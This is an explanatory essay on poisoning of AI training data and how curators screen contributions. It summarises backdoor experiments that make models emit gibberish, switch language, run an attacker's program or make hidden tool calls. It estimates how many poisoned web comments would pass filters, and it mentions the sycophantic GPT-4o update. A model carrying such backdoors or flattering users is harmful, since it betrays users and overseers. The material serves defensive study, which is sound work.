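# Screening outside contributions to shared AI systems against poisoning

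## What outsiders contribute and how it can be screened

Most large AI systems contain material from outsiders. These contributions include web pages, encyclopedia edits, ratings of answers, training updates computed on other people's machines, whole models and add-on skills for AI agents. The curator is the person, crowd or program that decides which contributions enter the shared system. Screening is the curator's attempt to keep out contributions that would make the system worse. Some of these are accidents, and others are poisoning, which means that someone supplied them to change how the system behaves. A misaligned input is any contribution that pushes a system away from the behaviour its maintainers intend, whether or not the contributor meant harm.

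### A scanning error that reached chatbots

In the 1950s, the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed two papers in columns. A later scan merged the columns, joining "vegetative" from one to "electron" from the other, so the digital copies contained the term "vegetative electron microscopy", a laboratory technique that does not exist. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) reports that two papers from Iran used the term in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019, probably through mistranslation, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a Russian chemist writing under a pseudonym flagged the phrase in November 2022 on PubPeer, a forum for comments on published research.

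By then the nonsense term was also in language models. Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the original papers to see how each would continue the text. GPT-3 consistently produced the term. The later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. Based on what is public about the models' training data, the term most likely entered through Common Crawl, a huge archive of scraped web pages.

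The effect on users is harder to determine. A scientist who asks a chatbot to draft a methods section may well get the phrase back, and it became more frequent in print during the 2020s, reaching 22 papers by April 2025. But nobody can say how many of the 22 got the phrase from a chatbot, because the test shows only what models would write, and the two Iranian papers are older than GPT-3. Nobody ever submitted the phrase to an AI developer, and no curator considered it.

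### Where outsiders enter the making of a language model

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers adjust a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make it better at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data anyone can inspect. Its pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic PDFs, GitHub code, mathematical writing, Wikipedia and Wikibooks. A second stage used 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material, but even there about 6% was question-and-answer items generated from Reddit.

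People can contribute to pretraining data without applying or even owning a website. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies comment sections, where a stranger can post text on somebody else's page and wait for a crawler to collect it.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers fine-tune it on pairs of prompts and good responses, using the same kind of adjustment as before. People then compare two responses, y⁺ and y⁻, to the same prompt x. The developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a score r. They fit it so that the probability of a rater preferring y⁺ equals σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Finally, they adjust the language model towards responses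 with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Either way, a person who supplies false comparisons influences what the finished model tends to write.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) argues that anyone on the web can reach pretraining data, whereas attacks on these later stages assume access that ordinary web users lack. That is true of examples written by a closed team of annotators, but less true of ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users to the reward signals for an update of GPT-4o. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed the change to several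 revisions acting together and thought the clicks had probably amplified it, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

The stages also interact, which complicates screening for a curator who checks them one at a time. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. They measured the attack success rate, the share of tests in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted, in this case complying with harmful requests. They corrupted about 22 (0.5%) of the 4,500 fine-tuning examples that teach refusal. Clean preference training afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. But in the smallest model they tried, false preferences in no more than 1% of the comparison data then raised it to nearly 100%. Without the 22 corrupted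 examples, the attacker needed false preferences in 2% of the comparison data.

Outsiders can also influence a finished model if it searches the web before answering. A BBC technology journalist named Germain posted an article on his personal website declaring himself the best hot-dog eater in his profession. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours, he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Futurism explained that the trick depended on live search and did not change the training data. The skills that AI agents load to gain new abilities are also added after training.

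### Kinds of contributor, kinds of harm

Careless contributors make mistakes that they would gladly correct, like the bad scan and the mistranslated caption. Reward-seeking contributors want money, traffic or standing, and do not care what a model learns from them. Text written to climb search rankings is a familiar example, and Ettinger and colleagues discarded PDFs in which spam or search-optimisation keywords exceeded 0.4% of the words. Hostile contributors want to change the system itself. Poison Fountain, a campaign launched in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links to faulty computer code where AI crawlers will collect it. The aim stated on its website is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." Landymore (2026) noted in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that it was still unclear how many sites would join, or how easily AI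 companies could filter out the material.

Motive matters because large models tolerate scattered errors fairly well. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, contrast this tolerance for random noise with deliberate attacks, some of which succeeded by corrupting 0.001% of a dataset. Unlike random mistakes, an attacker's changes all push the model in the same direction. The microscopy phrase has features of both. It was an honest mistake, but it recurred in identical wording, which is probably why it stuck.

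Poisoning can cause general damage to a model, plant a backdoor, or shift the values or opinions the model expresses. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls general damage "availability poisoning" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It gives an early example in which researchers designed an attack on spam filters, using spam stuffed with words common in legitimate messages. When this spam enters a filter's training data, the filter blocks more legitimate mail. Curators usually notice general damage because ordinary measures of accuracy fall. A backdoor does not lower those measures, because ordinary tests do not contain the trigger that activates it.

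A shift in a model's values or opinions needs no trigger and affects everyone, but each answer may look acceptable by itself. Graf and colleagues test for it by checking whether a model assigns higher probability to statements favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. The GPT-4o update caused this kind of shift without a hostile contributor. The model had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model anyway.

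### Review, rejection and reward

A person or program can review contributions before or after they are published. Review before publication holds back every contribution until it is approved, which is infeasible by hand for datasets with billions of items. Wikipedia reviews edits after publication. Edits appear at once, and other editors revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, but anyone who copies the page before then also copies the vandalism. This approach works for careless contributors and casual vandals, who do not time their edits to coincide with a copy.

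All review depends on a bad contribution looking bad to the reviewer and not changing afterwards. Carlini and colleagues showed how the second assumption fails. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. When a domain name lapses, whoever buys it can choose which pictures later users download under the old captions. The team calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets for $60, and at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they studied, depending on the dataset, for $1,000. Their remedy was to publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for every file so that downloaders can detect a substitution. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted it, although the check also rejects harmless changes such as a resized image.

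Rejection applies a fixed test and excludes whatever fails. The test may be a rule, such as the limits Ettinger and colleagues set when they dropped PDFs that were more than 30% tables or contained more than 20% numbers. It may be a score, as when a program grades web pages for quality and the curator discards the lowest-graded pages. In an older scoring method that NIST describes, the curator trains a model with and without each item and excludes any item that lowers accuracy. The test may also be a vote among people or among several models trained on different parts of the data.

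Rules and scores depend on bad contributions differing measurably from good ones. Careless and spammy material often does differ, but a hostile contributor can try to remove the difference. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who runs the publicly released filters on a text before posting it. Crude rules also remove good material. A filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would delete articles that explain the error, including one by Snoswell and colleagues, who point this out.

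Rewards try to influence the contributor instead of filtering the contribution. The curator offers pay or status for good work, or requires a deposit that the contributor forfeits for bad work. This assumes that contributors value the reward more than whatever they would gain by misbehaving. It can make careless people more careful, and it can turn reward-seekers into useful contributors if the curator measures quality well; otherwise they will supply whatever scores highly. It offers little protection against the organisers of something like Poison Fountain, because they want to do damage and may be willing to lose a deposit to do it.

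### Why rare attacks make screening expensive

Any screening process has two error rates. The miss rate is the share of bad contributions that it accepts, and the wrongful rejection rate is the share of good contributions that it refuses. Suppose a project receives 100,000 contributions, of which 100 are bad, and its reviewer has a miss rate of 5% and a wrongful rejection rate of 2%.

| | Accepted | Refused | Total |
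|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Good | 97,902 | 1,998 | 99,900 |
| All | 97,907 | 2,093 | 100,000 |

The reviewer refuses 95 of the 100 bad items and lets in five. The reviewer also refuses 1,998 of the 99,900 good items, so only 95 of the 2,093 refused items, about 4.5%, are bad. This happens even though the reviewer is quite accurate, because good items outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, and 2% of the good items is many more than 95% of the bad ones.

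Even with a miss rate of zero, the bad share of the refused pile would rise only to 4.8%. To raise it to half, the project would have to cut the wrongful rejection rate from 2% to just under 0.1%. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, similarly found that, under reasonable assumptions, false alarms are the limiting factor in the performance of software that watches computer networks for break-ins.

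The project can recheck everything it refused. At five minutes an item, this would take about 174 hours, and reviewers would re-read 22 items for each bad one they confirmed. Or the project can let the refusals stand and lose nearly 2,000 good contributions, along with some of the people who made them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

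### One person, many accounts

The miss rate also determines how many documents an attacker has to submit. Graf and colleagues, drawing on earlier experiments, take 250 documents to be enough for a backdoor. At a miss rate of 5%, an attacker would need about 5,000 submissions to get that many accepted. A limit of ten submissions per account wouldn't prevent this if the attacker could open 500 accounts.

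This is a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many contributors to gain votes, influence or rewards. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, analysed it for networks of computers that store files or do work for one another. He proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible, except under conditions that no large network could meet. For example, if a network requires every account to demonstrate a minimum amount of computing power, an attacker with ten times that minimum can run ten accounts. If the network checks accounts at different times, the attacker can use the same machine to pass every check and create any number of accounts.

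Multiple accounts undermine voting most directly. If three approvals admit a contribution, someone with three accounts can admit anything. More generally, if a system tolerates bad behaviour from a third of its accounts and each bad actor runs ten, it can tolerate only one bad actor for every thirty accounts. Reputation is no safer. The computer scientist Konjevod observed that a person who can create identities can create them with fake reputations. Letting trusted members vouch for newcomers does not help either. Douceur showed that an attacker with enough accepted accounts to meet the vouching requirement can use them to admit an unlimited number of others.

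An authority that ties each account to one real person would solve much of this, though it would do some harm to projects that depend on anonymous volunteers. Deposits are a weaker substitute. At $100 per account, the 500 accounts tie up $50,000, which will deter a prankster but perhaps not a company with a grudge. If the curator refunds each deposit before the next account opens, an attacker can open all 500 with the same $100.

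## Web pages in pretraining data: how many bad documents are needed and how many pass the filters

Automatic filters review the crawled web pages that developers use for training. An attacker's effort depends on how many poisoned documents a backdoor requires and what share of them passes the filters. In pretraining experiments before 2025, the attacker usually controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, a lot of text for an outsider to place on the web.

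### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage is the right measure. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

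The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so it is low for fluent prose and very high for random tokens. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

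The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training at each size, after the models had trained on the same number of poisoned documents, though the larger models had trained on far more clean text.

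This makes it less likely that adding clean data will dilute the poison enough to stop an attack. If poisoned documents had to make up 0.1% of the training tokens, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the length used here for the 13-billion-parameter model, and more for later models with larger datasets. If the requirement stays at 250 documents, doubling the size of the crawl gives the attacker more places to plant them without increasing the number needed. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. Another likely reason is that clean text rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to correct how the model responds to the trigger.

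Full training runs are expensive, so the team studied other factors by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published intermediate versions. This time the backdoor switched the model's output from English to German. As the poisoned share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. It made little difference whether the team started from a version saved a quarter of the way through the original training, halfway through or near the end.

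The arrangement of the poisoned examples mattered somewhat. Models adjust their parameters after each batch of examples, and when the team packed many poisoned examples into one batch, the attack needed more of them in total. The team suspects the model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data before the attack works. Poisoned documents scattered across the web would seldom land in the same batch, so this effect is unlikely to hinder a real attacker.

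### Fine-tuning and further clean training

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German. That attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

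For the Llama runs, they fitted this formula for the attack success rate *S*, where *n* is the total number of examples and *β* the number of poisoned ones:

*S* = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

As *β* grows, the exponent approaches zero and *S* approaches 0.86. For a given success rate, the formula implies that going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples required by only three or four. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so this one is best read as a description of these runs.

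Training settings had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. In the German experiment with GPT-3.5, lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, to a sixteenth of its highest value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The "fixed count" therefore hardly depends on the size of the dataset, but it can differ a lot between developers.

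Later training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 steps, at a pace that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data. In Llama, when all the poisoned examples came at the start, long fine-tuning on clean data brought the rate close to zero. The team also trained the models against the unwanted behaviour directly, using German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero in Pythia. The examples did not need to contain the trigger, but a developer would have to guess what the backdoor does before using this method.

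The main experiment does not show whether 250 documents would be enough to teach a model anything worse than producing gibberish. Random output is easy to teach, and a user would notice it at once. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. The team's 72 models had at most 13 billion parameters, and the team did not apply fine-tuning or preference training to them.

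### Tests of the fixed count in 2026

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor had to survive clean fine-tuning, preference training and practice on command-line tasks. The researchers gave each test prompt to the agent 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once.

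With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0.0% at all three model sizes. With 2,500, it was never above 1.4% at the end of training. The attack worked well only when poison made up 0.1% of the data, about 500,000 documents. At that level, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that might occur in a user's request, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string. The two smaller models reached 51.9% and 13.1% with the ordinary trigger.

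So 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. These results do not settle whether a harder backdoor also needs a fixed, but larger, number of documents. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. These rates fit neither a fixed number of documents nor a fixed percentage of the training data, and the researchers trained only one model for each condition.

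Evidence from fine-tuning is firmer. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs in which researchers tried to plant a hidden tool call in a 4-billion-parameter model. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked in at least 90% of tests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when those examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. When the researchers grouped the runs by percentage of poisoned examples, they found no steady trend. This supports the idea that a backdoor takes a fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a fixed percentage, but the threshold here is roughly ten times the one for making GPT-3.5 switch to German.

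Clean examples can even help an attacker. In the *SilentCall* runs, they kept the backdoor hidden, because a model that had seen too few of them also misbehaved without the trigger and was easy to catch. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect. It also found that the number of poisoned examples alone sometimes predicted little. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, a model never answered in German in nine runs with small batches, but did so for up to 30% of triggered prompts in some runs with larger batches. The clean examples were number sequences, and replacing all of them with general instructions eliminated the effect.

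General damage to a model follows another rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a poisoned model predicts clean text than an otherwise identical clean model. They define the damage as Δ = P(poisoned)/P(clean) − 1, where P is each model's perplexity on clean text, and found that

Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

where *ε* is the poisoned share of the training tokens. *C* and *a* depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. The authors prove that *a* should normally be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with *ε*. Their measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they propose that rare but informative examples in the data cause the difference.

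Here the percentage of poisoned documents matters, so clean data dilutes the poison. Campaigns like Poison Fountain would have to add more poisoned documents as the training data grows, whereas someone planting a simple backdoor would not.

### From a comment section to a training set

An attacker's documents also have to reach the training set. A typical curation pipeline starts by extracting the main text of each page and discarding menus and other boilerplate. Simple rules then remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. A language classifier removes pages in unwanted languages, and a quality classifier scores the rest by how closely they resemble material such as encyclopedia articles or educational texts. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies.

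Graf and colleagues estimated how often text posted in a public comment section would survive all this. They break the probability into three stages:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment extracted, if the page has comments) × P(page passes the filters, if the comment is extracted)

For the first stage, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive for signs of common comment systems and found them on 3.4%. They replaced existing comments in the stored copies with poisoned questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, without posting anything on real websites. They then ran the pages through the extraction software and filters used for Dolma 3, the dataset used to train Olmo 3. In a separate check, they posted comments to a private copy of WordPress, the most common comment platform, and confirmed that the text appeared in the extracted page.

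The following table applies their rates to a million crawled pages.

| Stage | Share that survives | Pages left, rounded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Crawled pages | | 1,000,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

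The three filters together pass 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the whole chain passes about 0.13%. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Someone who commented on every page with a comment section could therefore affect more documents than Wikipedia supplies.

The filters seem to do little against the poison itself. Only 7.2% of pages passed with their original comments, so most would have failed without the poison. Replacing the comments lowered the pass rate by about a quarter, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The filters score whole pages, and a short comment is usually a small part of one. This may also explain why pages did not survive significantly more often after GPT-4.1 reworded the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters. Deduplication made no difference either, presumably because adding the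 same comment to two different articles does not make them duplicates.

### How many pages an attacker would need

Combining this estimate with the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues gives

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages.

This is the number of pages an attacker would have to try if they picked pages at random from the crawl. Most of these pages have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,400 times. Graf and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million pages are needed and consider that feasible with automated posting.

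The calculation makes several assumptions that favour the attacker. It treats every comment section as open, but in a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 accepted posts from people without an account. An attacker who used only pages like these would have to go through about 840,000 pages. Spam filters and moderators on live sites would stop some of the posts, and stored copies do not show how many. The comment also has to stay online until the crawler returns, and the attacker probably cannot predict when that will be, whereas someone vandalising Wikipedia can time an edit to a scheduled snapshot. Developers with other crawlers and filters would get different rates.

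The most doubtful assumption is that 250 short comments would poison a model as effectively as 250 long documents. The poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has perhaps 50. The 250 comments would supply about 12,500 tokens of poison instead of 420,000, and neither study tested whether that is enough to plant even the gibberish backdoor. The figure of 190,000 pages is a useful rough minimum for a simple attack, but an agent backdoor like the one described above would take far more.

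### Advertisements and rewritten text

Advertisements, which anyone can pay to place on other people's pages, do not appear to give attackers a way to add text to Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. Websites normally load advertisements only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves pages without running it.

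The researchers then opened 10,000 pages in a browser that did run the code. Three quarters of the slots now held ads in separate frames, whose contents the extraction software could not read. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but when the researchers checked it by hand, they found only Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code. The attack failed because of how advertising networks deliver ads, and no filter had to detect it.

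Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on poisoned documents that had already passed the filters, using GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase about 250 to 300 of each type. Random characters after a trigger survived in only 1.2% of documents. At that rate, an attacker would need more than 20,000 gibberish documents to get 250 through, so rewriting would be a strong defence against the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted.

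Rewriting worked less well when the poison was in the meaning of the text. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. In examples meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the harmful content survived in 70.0%, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Paraphrasing tends to drop odd strings and keep the message, so it offers little protection when the message is the poison. Some poisoned fine-tuning data also keeps its effect after paraphrasing.

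### What the comments did to models

Graf and colleagues also trained models to test whether such claims change a model's preferences. They used three pairs of rivals: Boeing and Airbus, Citroën and Renault, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers favouring one company, drew 40 for the poison and kept 20 for testing. A model's score is the share of test questions for which it gives the favourable answer a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%.

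The table gives the change in that score, in percentage points, for poison written as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The percentages in the headings are shares of the pretraining tokens. Instruction tuning used only clean data.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.001% poison, after tuning | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, after tuning |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
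| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the larger dose moved every model by about 20 points. The effect of the smaller dose, 0.001%, grew with model size. The larger models trained on more text, so this dose came to about 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. This fits the idea that the number of poisoned tokens matters more than their share of the training data, although the researchers did not vary the two separately.

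Instruction tuning removed most of the shift in the larger models. The format of the poison also mattered. When the researchers removed the labels marking the text as a conversation, so that it looked more like a normal comment, the 1.3-billion-parameter model still shifted by 18.2 points before tuning but ended 0.3 points below the clean model afterwards.

By these numbers, a campaign to change opinions looks like much more work than the gibberish backdoor. The 520,000 tokens amount to roughly 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, someone would have to try about 8 million pages to get that many into a training set, and the final shift would be 2.3 points in a small model.

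The trend with size is the opposite of the one in *Agentic Backdoors*, where larger models kept more of the poison through later training. This may be because clean tuning data never contains the backdoor's trigger, while a general preference can affect any answer. Graf and colleagues also used very small models, so it is hard to say what would happen to a preference in a commercial model.

### Poison already on the web

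Opponents of AI have started supplying bad text, so researchers can test its effects without simulated comments. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the output of Poison Fountain and of "tarpits", programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. They checked eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as sources of such material, and found 564 distinct documents from three of them in the Common Crawl archives for January to June 2026. Of these, 495 came from a tarpit called Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's homemade tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain.

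That is more than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used, but the comparison is misleading because their documents all taught the same response to the same trigger, and the tarpit pages are assorted nonsense. Few of the tarpit pages are likely to reach a model. The researchers searched two 2025 crawls in FineWeb, a public training dataset, for 36 Nepenthes pages that Common Crawl had stored, and found only one of them among more than 443 million documents.

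Poison Fountain's output is harder to filter because it resembles normal code and technical writing. Three annotators examined 322 samples and found errors in 68% of them, including misuse of real programming tools, false facts and broken logic. The researchers then ran the code through the public filters for StarCoder2, an open programming model. The filters accepted 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the examined code samples, 66.5% were faulty before filtering, as were 65.2% of those that passed. The test assumes that someone uploads the code to public repositories, where StarCoder2's developers collected their data.

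FineWeb's filters passed 13.0% of Poison Fountain's text, those for the C4 dataset passed 50.8%, and DCLM's passed 0.1%. DCLM's filters, the strictest of the three, also passed only 0.2% of genuine technical documentation, so even they did not single out the errors. Most of the rejected poison failed a rule that most words in a document must contain a letter, and that rule rejected genuine documentation even more often.

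Whether pages like the homemade tarpit's pass FineWeb's filters depends heavily on their format. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the tarpit's page layout and filled it with generated nonsense, and 91.9% of the pages passed. When they deleted the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, only 16.4% passed. Deduplication reduced 179 stored copies from this tarpit to 55 documents, because the tarpit served the same pages under many addresses. But deduplication removed only 16 of 525 copies from Nepenthes and Poison Fountain, which generate new text for each address or request.

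The researchers did not train models on any of this material, so its effect on them is unknown. They also ran poisoned data from three published attacks through the same filters, and the share that passed was always within 6.4 percentage points of the share for the clean originals.

Curators could check whether documents are correct as well as well formed, but checking correctness is hard to automate. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as their human annotators. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human labels, while the annotators scored 0.92 against each other.

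Checking where text comes from may be more practical. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing successive crawls to find newly added text. Removing comments would prevent poisoning through them, but would also remove useful discussions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers watch for public announcements of poisoning sites and block their addresses. This should work against campaigns that recruit openly, such as Poison Fountain, but someone planting a backdoor has good reason to keep it secret.

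## Wikipedia: edits reviewed after they are published

Unlike a general web crawl, Wikipedia has editors who read and correct what strangers add. An editor can recognise a false statement that an automatic filter would let through. Partly because of this review, developers give Wikipedia extra weight in training. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) reports that three public training sets, The Pile, RedPajama and Dolma, count its text two to five times.

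### How editors and programs catch bad edits

Some checks apply before readers see an edit. Volunteers write edit filters, which compare each edit with known patterns of abuse, such as a new account deleting most of an article. A filter can warn the editor, flag the edit for review or block it. Administrators can also protect a page so that only established accounts can change it.

A stricter system hides newcomers' edits from readers until an experienced editor approves them. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers, reports that the German edition introduced it in 2008 and uses it on nearly all articles. English Wikipedia's editors debated it from 2009 to 2017 and settled on using it for about 0.06% of articles, roughly 4,000 out of seven million.

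For most English Wikipedia articles, review starts after an edit is published. Bots revert blatant vandalism, often within seconds. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, makes one such tool, called Automoderator. It uses a model to estimate how likely other editors are to revert an edit, and reverts the edit itself if the score passes a threshold. At one threshold, the foundation's engineers estimated a false positive rate of about 1%. They proposed to approximate that rate for existing bots by counting how many of a bot's reverts other editors undo. This would give the share of reverts that are mistakes, not the wrongful rejection rate.

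Lowering the threshold for flagging an edit catches more vandalism but also more good edits. The Wikimedia Foundation tested revert-risk scores on about 3.4 million edits to German Wikipedia from August 2024 to September 2025 to find the threshold that would flag 15% of the edits nobody had reverted, which is about 500,000 edits, or some 1,270 a day. A bot that reverted them all would drive people away, but volunteers could use the same scores to decide which edits to check first.

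These volunteers are called patrollers. In *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025) measured how much work a model could save them on Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of structured facts, which receives about ten edits a second. To find 99% of the vandalism in the test, patrollers would have had to check 55% of the edits with the model then in use, and 29% with the researchers' new model. Most of the checking with the new model would have been to find the last few cases, since checking 9% of the edits would have found 90% of the vandalism.

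The new model flagged edits by unregistered users 4.4 times as often as edits by registered users, and the old model flagged them 5.7 times as often. Unregistered users commit more vandalism, so some difference is justified. But earlier research cited by Trokhymovych and colleagues found that newcomers whose edits are reverted are less likely to stay, and Wikipedia depends on newcomers for its future patrollers.

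### Rules on text written by AI

Language models let one person produce edits much faster than volunteers can check them. In early March 2026, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited other pages, according to Reporters' Lab (2026), a journalism research centre. On 20 March, English Wikipedia's editors accepted a rule against using language models to generate or rewrite article text. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that "editors were being overwhelmed" by cases involving AI. The previous rule had prohibited only generating new articles from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

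Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) describes two exceptions to the new rule. Editors may use a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles. The German edition had already adopted a broader ban, with almost two thirds of voters in favor, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

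Editors cannot reliably tell whether a given paragraph came from a model, so English Wikipedia also judges the contributor. Under its guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, editors may revert a person's edits to existing pages without reviewing each one if that person has an established history of using AI. This saves a lot of work but will remove some good edits. It is less useful against someone who opens a new account, which has no history.

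Advice may work better on people who mean well. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* describes a programme in which students write for Wikipedia. The organisation ran their text through an AI detector, and the flagged share peaked in spring 2025. The share fell to just above 10% after the organisation began giving guidance that autumn. However, some students may just have learned to avoid detection, and a hostile contributor would ignore the advice or write the text by hand.

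### How a snapshot can preserve a reverted edit

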